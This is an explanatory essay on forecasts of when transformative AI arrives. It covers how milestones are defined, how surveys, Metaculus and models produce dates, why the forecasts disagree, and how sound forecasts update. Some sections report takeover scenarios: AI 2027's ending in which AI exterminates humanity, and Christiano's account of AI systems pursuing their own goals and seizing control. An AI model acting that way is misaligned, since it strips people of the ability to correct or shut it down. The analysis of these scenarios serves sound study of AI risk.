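# Do forecasts of when transformative AI arrives agree on a date, and do they react soundly to news?

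## What do these forecasts predict, and how is a date produced?

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated milestone, such as the ability to do most human jobs. Researchers have published such estimates since at least the 1980s. Today the dates come from surveys, forecasting websites, quantitative models and individuals who announce a date and revise it when news arrives. Officials, investors and research funders use these forecasts to judge how soon to prepare. Some of the best-known forecasters also fear that, after the milestone, people may lose control of AI or AI may kill everyone.

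We need to know which event each date refers to before we can judge whether the dates agree and whether forecasters change their minds by the right amount when evidence comes in.

### The events

The most common target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and researchers checked, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of researchers often use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead, which has meant either machines that carry out most professions as well as a typical person or machines that outperform people at every task. A stricter standard, top-human-expert-dominating AI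 (TED-AI), requires matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even "matches humans at most tasks" leaves open which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Modellers often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Transformative AI could come long after AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide deployment and from measurable change in the economy. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades to appear. Software spreads faster than electric motors,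 so the same lag may not apply. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

Other forecasters predict when AI research will be automated. The main milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A later milestone is recursive self-improvement, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention. Automating AI research matters to these forecasters because AI that speeds up the research yields better AI, which speeds up the research again. They call a runaway version of this feedback loop an intelligence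 explosion. They expect it to produce superintelligence, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Loss of human control and human extinction are also distinct events. People lose control when they can no longer correct AI systems, shut them down or change the course of events. Some writers use "loss of control" to mean a gradual decline in human influence, and others use it as a euphemism for everyone's death. From here on, "doom forecast" means a forecast of extinction or of permanent loss of control.

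### Why a "doom date" is usually something else

News reports often attach the date forecast for one of these events to another. In January 2026, the Romanian news outlet Antena 3 ran the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end comes later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The story relayed a Guardian report about Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project. He and his co-authors had moved their date for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and put superintelligence at about 2034. Their update gave no date for the destruction of humanity, a fact included in the body of the story.

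The mistake is easy to make because Kokotajlo's group had earlier put all these events into one narrative. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, summarises the scenario. Coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. In one of its endings, AI kills all humans by the mid-2030s. A reader who remembers 2027 as the year of doom has confused the start of the intelligence explosion with the extinction that follows years later in that ending.

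Careful forecasters' statements can also be confused with one another when they are quoted together. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) opened with three alarmed quotations. Kokotajlo expected the intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a world where, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government falls. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, said that some evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. The article is right that the mood had darkened, but the three statements can't be averaged into a date because they forecast different events. Only Christiano's dates a catastrophe, which most of humanity would survive, and he offered it as a possibility rather than as what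 he most expected.

### A date summarises a curve

A full timeline forecast assigns a probability to every possible date. Forecasters usually write it cumulatively, giving for each year the chance that the milestone will have arrived by then. The numbers below are an invented example of a forecast made at the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Chance that the milestone has arrived | Average chance added per year since the previous row |
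|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5 points |
| 2028 | 17% | 12 points |
| 2029 | 27% | 10 points |
| 2030 | 35% | 8 points |
| 2031 | 42% | 7 points |
| 2032 | 47% | 5 points |
| 2033 | 50% | 3 points |
| 2040 | 68% | 2.6 points |
| 2100 | 90% | 0.4 points |
| Ever | 92% | |

The median date is when the middle column reaches 50%, which here is the end of 2033. The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2028, because it has the largest entry in the right-hand column, 12 points. The chance of "never" is the 8% that remains at the bottom.

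So this forecaster can truthfully name 2028 as the most likely year and 2033 as the median. Someone who hears only "2028" will probably take it as a prediction that the milestone arrives by then, although the forecaster puts the chance of that at 17%. If 2029 begins without the milestone, the forecast has not failed, because the forecaster gave that outcome an 83% chance.

The gap arises because the curve is lopsided. The milestone cannot arrive before today but can arrive at any time afterwards, so if it doesn't arrive in the early years, a forecaster can spread the remaining probability over many later ones. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog adds that projected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers slows over time, which stretches the late part of the curve. The gap also explains how *AI 2027* could have that title when the medians were later. According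 to Antena 3, the team had called 2027 its "most likely" date for fully autonomous coding, while some members expected it later. Kokotajlo wrote afterwards that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 on the day of publication.

Real curves have this shape too. In early 2025, the forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, the best-known public forecasting site, had a median of April 2030. A quarter of the probability lay before October 2026 and a quarter after April 2038, so the later half of the curve was much more spread out than the earlier half. The last 1.7% lay beyond 2199, which covers both "very late" and "never".

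Two other summaries cause confusion. Some forecasters give a median that assumes the milestone will arrive. The table gives a 92% chance that it ever does, so this median is the date when the cumulative probability reaches half of that, or 46%. That happens during 2032, about a year before the plain median. The prediction market Manifold shows an "expected" date, which is a mean, on its copy of the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A long tail of late dates makes the mean later than the median, and any probability on "never" leaves the mean undefined unless the site limits the range, as Manifold does at 2100.

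The table also helps to explain why forecasters rarely give a date for doom itself. Suppose the milestone is superintelligence, and a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that extinction follows whenever it arrives. The chance of extinction by this route is then at most 10% by the end of 2033 and about 18% over all time. It never reaches 50%, so the forecaster has no median date for extinction. Only people who think doom is more likely than not can have a median date for it, and everyone else has a probability of doom and a separate date for the AI that might cause it.

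### Where the numbers come from

Surveys collect forecasts from hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. In the largest series, run by the group AI Impacts, each respondent gives a few points on the curve, such as the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fit a smooth curve through each person's points and average the curves. A survey this large shows how widely opinions in the field differ, and repeating it can show whether they change. But knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting it, the researchers who answer may be unusually optimistic about their field, and a question's wording can shift the answers by decades.

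Anyone can sign up for a forecasting platform, which scores each participant once the outcome is known. Its forecasts change within days of news, while surveys take a year or more. Platforms work less well for questions about the distant future. Sarma and colleagues note that a bettor's money stays tied up until the question resolves, that markets with little trading can be manipulated, and that participants may not be representative.

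Quantitative models extend a measured trend until it reaches a threshold, which early models based on the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the operations per second of computers and the brain and predicted AGI in 2010; in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 estimated how much computation it would take to *train* something like a human brain, treated improvements in algorithms as extra computation, and arrived at a median date of 2050. Later models added the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development.

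A newer family of models starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the simplest version, if the horizon today is *h*, the target is *H* and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the target is *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*) months away. At the end of 2025, METR put the best horizon at a 50% success rate at nearly five hours. If we round that to five and set the target at a working month of 160 hours, the horizon has to grow 32-fold, which takes five doublings. The date falls in late 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, and in the summer of 2027 if each takes four. Raising the target to a working year of 2,000 hours adds about 25 months at the slower pace. The modeller has to decide which target amounts to an automated engineer, and that decision can matter as much as the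 data. The full models are more elaborate. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model used the time horizon to set how much computation, adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would need.

Personal judgement is the fourth source, and the other three also depend on it. A named forecaster typically looks at the models, the surveys and the latest results, allows for whatever they seem to leave out, and states a median. That median can change without any news. In the discussion under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one commenter gave early 2031 as a median for full automation of AI research, with a 25% chance by mid-2028. After thinking it over, the commenter moved to somewhat longer timelines and conceded that these views "aren't that stable on reflection".

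### How Metaculus makes one date out of many

Journalists and researchers cite Metaculus more than any other platform for AGI dates. Each participant uses sliders to draw a probability curve over future dates. To form its "Community Prediction", Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, leaves out bots by default, and numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest. Forecast number *n* gets a weight proportional to e^√*n*, so newer forecasts count more. Metaculus then merges the weighted curves into one and uses its median as the headline date.

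Roughly 1,800 people have answered the general AI question. With that many standing forecasts, this weighting gives half of the total weight to the newest 60 or so, about 3% of participants. The community date can therefore jump when a few dozen attentive people update their forecasts or a few dozen newcomers arrive, even if most participants change nothing.

Metaculus also withdraws stale forecasts automatically, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. This has very little effect on its AGI questions. The general AI question opened in 2020 and, according to the dates listed in 2025, closes in 2199, so a forecast can stand for almost 18 years before the default rule removes it. The aggregate stays current almost entirely because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts.

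What the crowd is predicting is narrower than the word AGI suggests. The easier of the two main questions, now about "weakly general AI", first appeared as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. In that wording a single unified system had to do four things:

- pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot award;
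- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

A public demonstration settles the question, and so does a credible statement by the developers that their system could do it all. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

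The harder question is about the first "general AI system". According to the February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask it. It must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and pass a programming test at the level of a job interview.

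Neither list of criteria mentions jobs, economic growth, AI research or human control. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI and probably make the platform's dates earlier than those from surveys. That seems right for the weak version. The Ferrari task could make the harder version's date later, because a system that had automated all of AI research but could not handle small plastic parts would not meet the criteria. Some of the uncertainty is also unrelated to capability, since a company with a suitable system may never train it on a 1984 video game.

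### Calibration

The standard test of a forecaster is calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. The test needs many forecasts with known outcomes. Metaculus has a good calibration record on well-specified, short-term questions, but that does not guarantee the same skill on an unprecedented event decades away.

Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI's arrival, because it has not happened yet, and when it does, there will be only one outcome to check forecasts against. If AGI arrives in 2030, the forecaster in the table, who gave that year 8 points, will look better than one who gave it 2, but a single result cannot show whether the difference came from skill or luck.

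Until the predicted milestone arrives, the passage of time can only show that a forecast was too early. Moravec's first date, 2010, has passed, and a forecaster who had put 95% on AGI by 2025 would already have been badly wrong. We can't yet test a median of 2060 this way.

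## Do the forecasts agree on a date?

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive did not agree on a date in late 2026. Published medians ranged from 2027 to 2050, and most of that gap remains when we compare only forecasts of similar milestones. People often judge these forecasts by whether the forecasters agree, because there is no outcome to check them against. Forecasters within some groups agreed more closely, but they often relied on the same evidence.

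### The dates in late 2026

The earliest medians come from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define SAR as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028.

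The most distant median dates come from surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts alongside superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026), the Institute reported that the experts' median for AGI was 2050. AI Impacts' late 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for HLMI.

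Forecasts on Metaculus fall in between. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed a median of August 2028 for the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and October 2032 for the one that involves assembling a model Ferrari. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write AI 2027, gave a median of 2034 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* in June 2026.

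AI companies name dates too, usually without probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), he added that the company might completely fail to reach it. Altman's date is not a median forecast, because a company can set a goal that it has less than a 50% chance of reaching.

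| Forecaster | Milestone | Made | Median or stated date | Other points on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR: a company prefers AI researchers alone to the best humans without AI | Nov 2026 | 2027 | |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Nov 2026 | | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI: matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Mar 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 (expectation) | |
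| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Oct 2025 | Mar 2028 (goal) | |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests, including a Turing test and a video game | Jul 2026 | Aug 2028 | In Aug 2025, when the median was Apr 2027: 25% by Jan 2026, 75% by Jun 2030 |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four harder tests, including assembling the model car | Jul 2026 | Oct 2032 | In early 2025, when the median was Apr 2030: 25% by Oct 2026, 75% by Apr 2038 |
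| Astral Codex Ten | AGI: able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Jun 2026 | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| AI Impacts' survey | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Late 2023 | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI: outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | |
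| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | |

The Institute's dates are conditional. It asked for the chance that most of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming that this happens. The median chance was 80%. Someone who holds both median views gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, and reaches 50% some years later.

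### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Some of the disagreement over dates arises because the forecasts predict different events. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher before it has an AI that can do every white-collar job, and a system could pass Metaculus's weaker test without being either.

Two of the forecasts use identical criteria, because Manifold copied Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In spring 2026, Manifold's expected date was 2036, while the Metaculus median in March was September 2032. The two may not disagree, because Manifold's date is a mean and Metaculus' is a median. The Manifold market also had few traders.

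Comparing Alexander with the Forecasting Research Institute is more useful. In the first half of 2026, both forecast when an AI would be able to do nearly all knowledge work, and their medians are 16 years apart. The Institute sets a higher standard. Alexander asks for an AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, while the Institute requires a commercially available system that beats strong professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its panel must also recognise the result. These extra requirements could explain a few years of the gap. To explain all 16, the last tenth of occupations would have to remain impossible to automate for a very long time after the rest had become possible.

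Different definitions don't explain the spread, because some harder milestones have earlier dates. TED-AI is harder than either of those two versions of AGI, since the AI has to beat top experts, but Lifland and colleagues give it the earliest date of the three. HLMI includes physical work, which the Institute's AGI leaves out, but AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI slightly earlier than the Institute's experts put AGI.

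Part of the gap comes from timing. Lifland and colleagues published just after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and the spring survey predates that estimate. But the gap was already large in August, when Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

So forecasters who mean roughly the same thing by AGI still disagree by well over a decade. I would not give a more precise figure, because no two of these groups answered the same question in the same month.

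The medians make the disagreement look sharper than it is. Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, so another forecaster's median could be ten years from his and still be a date he considers quite possible. AI Impacts' respondents gave HLMI about a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, Alexander gave AGI 25%, and Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI 35–65%. That is a serious disagreement, but none of them rules 2027 out, and even the highest estimate leaves a 35% chance that TED-AI takes longer.

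The dates cluster within groups. The AI Futures forecasters all expect SAR in 2027, and the companies' dates fall between late 2026 and early 2028. The three survey medians fall between 2047 and 2050, even though AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a mixed panel and a group of generalists.

The groups may give different dates because they hold different theories. In early 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* described the debate as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates left to people who expect current AI methods to fail. That seems a fair description of people who build timeline models, but it doesn't fit the Institute's panel, where the median expert said 2050, so about half gave that year or later. Either many of these experts doubt the current methods, or they accept them and expect the final steps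 to take decades.

### Forecasts that date the catastrophe

Very few people have published a date for the catastrophe itself, and others tend to leave out the conditions attached to those dates when they quote them.

The best-known date comes from the AI 2027 scenario. In its darker ending, AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres, according to HotNews.ro. Some accounts give "the mid-2030s", which is about five years later. The date belongs to one branch of a story that its authors offered as one possibility among several. They gave no probability for extinction in that year, and the whole sequence must be less likely than its least likely step.

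In November 2026, two forecasters described a loss of control that could be only months away. One of them, Eli Lifland, wrote when announcing his group's new dates that he feared people "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reproduces the statement. Read literally, it covers February to November 2027, roughly when Lifland now expects SAR.

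Lifland gave no probability, and "might" could mean a small one. He also didn't say that anyone would die in that period. Mowshowitz distinguishes a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, from a visible takeover and from everyone's death. Lifland's words fit the point of no return best, and people could pass it without noticing.

Paul Christiano was more explicit, saying in lectures published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run things as humans do today, and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after the takeover. He saw "meaningful risk" within six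 to 12 months but added that "much of the risk is further out".

Christiano's most quotable estimate, which has no date, put the chance of takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI "as quickly as we can in the easiest way we can". He hoped the true chance was much lower, because he didn't expect people to build it that way. He also said that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply a figure, so any number was someone's subjective opinion. Combining the coin flip with the six to 12 months would attribute to him a forecast he didn't make.

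He did give estimates for the coming year in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He put the risk at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed. He also gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year "on the current development trajectory, if we do not slow".

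These figures are consistent. If a third of the full-speed futures contain superintelligence within a year, and half of those end in takeover, the risk for the year is about 17%, which matches "significantly" more than 10%. On Christiano's own numbers, the most likely outcome over the next year is no takeover, even if nobody slows down, so they are far from a prediction of doom in 2027.

Mowshowitz read the same evidence and called it unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that humanity would pass the point of no return during 2027. So the people who give the earliest dates for catastrophe think it has less than a 50% chance of happening in that period. They are alarmed because they consider a 10% chance far too high for an outcome that bad.

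### Is AI always twenty years away?

People have long suspected that the date in an AI forecast depends more on the forecaster than on the technology. One version of this suspicion is Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which is that people always predict human-level AI about 30 years in the future. Another is the Maes-Garreau law, which is that forecasters expect AI just before the end of their own lives, in time for it to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, formulated the Maes-Garreau law in 2007 from the ideas of Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau.

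Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested both ideas in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database of predictions published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range and the year by which they saw a 50% chance when someone gave a probability. Some cases needed judgement. "Within thirty years", for instance, could mean a range with its midpoint 15 years away or a deadline 30 years away.

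The Maes-Garreau law, which says that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, fit the forecasts poorly. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. About 17% would have done so if the predictions had been spread evenly over the 30 years on either side of that date.

A version of Platt's law did better. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions by people the paper labelled experts, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by people it labelled non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, and many people have since repeated this conclusion.

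AI Impacts later found that this conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. The public database had a column for how each prediction was made, and one of its entries, "expert authority", meant roughly that the prediction relied on expert intuition without further argument. No column recorded who was an expert. The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, the same numbers as in the paper's two groups. Sotala agreed that the label had probably been mistaken for a record of who was an expert, and Armstrong also accepted the correction.

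The mix-up put some people on both sides of the comparison. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good and Jürgen Schmidhuber each counted as an expert for one prediction and a non-expert for another. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert.

The finding about how far ahead predictions fall still held, but more weakly. Armstrong returned to an edited version of the data, sorted by the forecasters' actual occupations, and counted how many predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead.

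| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a clear preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except "everyone else", though he called the data incredibly sparse. The groups now look quite different from one another, which reverses the paper's most famous claim. We can't tell from this difference who was right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism could have led them into the field rather than come from their expertise.

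Armstrong and Sotala reported a common explanation for the preferred distance: forecasters choose a date about 20 years off because it makes their work sound relevant but can't embarrass them before they retire. They could also arrive at this distance innocently. Someone who thinks AGI has a steady 3% chance of arriving each year will have a median about 23 years away, and if nothing changes their mind, it will still be 23 years away a decade later. A constant distance is therefore compatible with honest ignorance, although it means the forecaster has learned nothing that points either way.

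Forecasts can agree on a calendar year or on a number of years away. If everyone keeps saying "20 years", the predicted date moves a year later every year, whereas it stays the same if everyone keeps saying "2029", as Kurzweil did for a computer passing the Turing test. Armstrong and Sotala could detect clustering at a fixed number of years away because the predictions they studied were made decades apart. Forecasts made in a single month can't show which pattern holds, since in 2026 "2029" and "three years away" mean the same thing.

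Individual forecasters who have revised their dates fit Platt's law poorly. Moravec put AGI 22 years away in 1988 and 41 years away in 1999. Cotra's 2020 model put it about 30 years away, which fits the law, but her own estimate in 2022 was 2040, only 18 years away. In late 2026, the AI Futures forecasts are about one year out, and the forecast on the harder Metaculus question is six years out. The surveys are the exception. The median was 24 years away for AI Impacts' respondents in 2023, and 21 and 24 years away for the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups in 2026. These results give some support to the suspicion that people say "about 20 years" when they don't know.

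### Is agreement evidence?

Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risk, has argued that several forecasting methods converge on a date near 2030, and that this convergence is a reason to believe that date. The principle is sound, because if methods with unrelated weaknesses give the same answer, a mistake in one of them is unlikely to explain the agreement.

The forecasts in the table do not converge on 2030 overall, since the surveys are nearly two decades away from it. The only forecasts that do converge are based mainly on trends in AI progress and on the judgement of people who follow those trends closely. It is also easy to list converging methods afterwards, because people stop citing the methods that missed. Moravec's comparison with the brain gave 2010, and Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model gave 2043. Alexander no longer finds Cotra's 2050s plausible, and even 2043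 feels late to him.

The more serious problem is that the methods share their data. Lifland and colleagues tried several approaches in November 2026 and got similar dates for SAR:

- Extrapolating AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, gave July or September 2027.
- Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Their full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress, gave February 2027.
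- Extrapolating people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

The four methods are not fully independent, because three of them depend on what was happening inside Anthropic. The full model and the research-taste extrapolation both rely on METR's estimate of progress there, and the automation figures are Anthropic's own. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If it is near the bottom of that range, the full model's date moves later, as does the date from the research-taste extrapolation, which assumes that the recent pace continues. People's own accounts, the method that depends least on METR's report, gave the latest date, even though the authors suspect that such accounts are too optimistic.

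Forecasters outside the group also revised their views because of the same report. Lifland and colleagues called it the biggest influence on their new dates. Christiano said his main updates of the preceding days came from the reporting by METR and Anthropic and from AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science. Earlier forecasts also share a source. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, observes that many famous charts of a coming takeoff use METR's time horizon and the data behind it.

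Forecasters also read one another. In arguing for his dates, Alexander starts from METR's time horizons, praises the AI Futures Project's modelling and leaves some probability on late dates partly because intelligent sceptics believe in them. Metaculus shows participants the community's numbers beside their own. It is sensible for each forecaster to consider other people's views, but anyone who tallies their forecasts is then partly counting the same opinion several times.

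In an invented example, ten people forecast the date of the same milestone, and each forecast contains two errors. One is typically five years and is shared by all ten because they use the same measurements. The other is typically seven years and is each person's own. The two errors are independent, so their squares (variances) add. A single forecast therefore has a variance of 25 + 49 = 74 and a typical error of 8.6 years, the square root of 74.

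Averaging the ten forecasts shrinks only the personal part of the error. The variance of the average is 25 + 49/10 = 29.9, a typical error of 5.5 years. If all the errors had been independent, the variance would have been 74/10 = 7.4, a typical error of 2.7 years. Since 74/29.9 is about 2.5, the average of the ten forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two or three independent ones. Because the shared variance of 25 remains however many forecasts are averaged, even a thousand would be slightly less accurate than three independent ones.

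In general, *n* forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ are as informative as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Here ρ is 25/74, or about 0.34. Nobody knows the correlation for real timeline forecasts, but they share so much evidence that 0.34 doesn't seem too high.

The spread of the ten dates doesn't reveal the error they share. The dates scatter by about seven years around their average, so someone who assumes they are independent will expect the average to be off by about 7/√10, or 2.2 years, when its typical error is 5.5. Copying makes the average seem even more accurate. If all ten forecasters read each other's forecasts and move halfway towards the group's average, the scatter falls to 3.5 years, but the average and its error stay the same.

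The 2027 forecasters may still all be right if METR's estimate is right. But their agreement adds little evidence beyond the estimate itself, and a forecast based on different data would be more informative than another based on the same report.

Naam looked for such data in what OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems completed at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparably detailed figures. METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, so both findings could be correct.

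## How should a sound forecast move when news arrives?

We can judge forecasters by how they change their minds, even while nobody knows who is right about the date. A sound forecaster's probabilities can jump, or creep in one direction for years, but the forecaster can never expect them to end up higher or lower on average than they are today. This rule doesn't apply to median dates, which most people quote.

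### The basic rule

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. Next month an evaluator will publish a measurement that either shows progress speeding up or doesn't. The forecaster thinks a speed-up has a 60% chance of appearing if AGI will arrive by then, and a 20% chance if it won't. With these invented numbers, 100 equally likely futures divide as follows.

| | Speed-up | No speed-up | Total |
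|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| No AGI by then | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

If the measurement shows a speed-up, 36 futures remain possible, and AGI arrives by 2030 in 24 of them, so the forecast should rise to 67%. If it shows no speed-up, AGI arrives by 2030 in 16 of the other 64 futures, so the forecast should fall to 25%. Before the news, the expected value of next month's forecast is 36% × 67% + 64% × 25%, or 40%, the same as today's forecast.

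This works for any numbers. If H is the claim and E the news, the law of total probability is

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

The left side is today's probability. The right side is the sum of the two probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, each weighted by the chance of holding it. So today's probability equals the expected value of tomorrow's, and a sequence with this property is called a martingale.

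People who write about AI risk usually call the rule "conservation of expected evidence", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), which derives it the same way. Statisticians knew it earlier, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites Goldstein (1983) for it.

The table also shows how far the forecast should move. A speed-up is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't, so seeing one triples the odds, from 40:60 to 120:60. A product launch that was equally likely either way should leave the forecast unchanged, however impressive it looks.

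### Large moves and one-sided evidence

Nobody can soundly plan to become more confident in a belief whatever the evidence shows. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a woman's fear as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because they believed witches put on a bold front. If either reaction would make the accusers more certain, they should already have been more certain before seeing it. Someone makes the same mistake if they take fast AI progress as a sign that AGI is near, and slow progress as a sign of the same thing because companies must be hiding their best systems.

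A sound forecast can move a lot, as long as its possible rises and falls balance when weighted by their probabilities, so a less likely move can be larger. In the example, a 36% chance of rising by 27 points offsets a 64% chance of falling by 15.

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa considered how much movement this permits. He imagined a probability of doom that starts at 50% and moves up or down by one point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. On average that takes 2,500 steps, so if the answer becomes clear over ten years, the forecast changes four or five times a week. One reader replied with the example of a forecaster who also starts at 50% but thinks doom could happen at any time in the next ten years, without warning. That forecaster's probability falls by about a tenth of a point in a typical week and moves by more than a point only if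 doom happens.

Both forecasters obey the rule, but they expect evidence to arrive in different ways. Kwa's version seems more realistic for AI, where some evidence comes out nearly every week. Still, the reader's example means we can't call a forecast sluggish just because it hardly moves.

A sound forecast has to use the available evidence as well as have revisions that average zero. Someone who says 40% every month, whatever the news, meets the second requirement but not the first, because staying at 40% after the measurement comes out ignores evidence.

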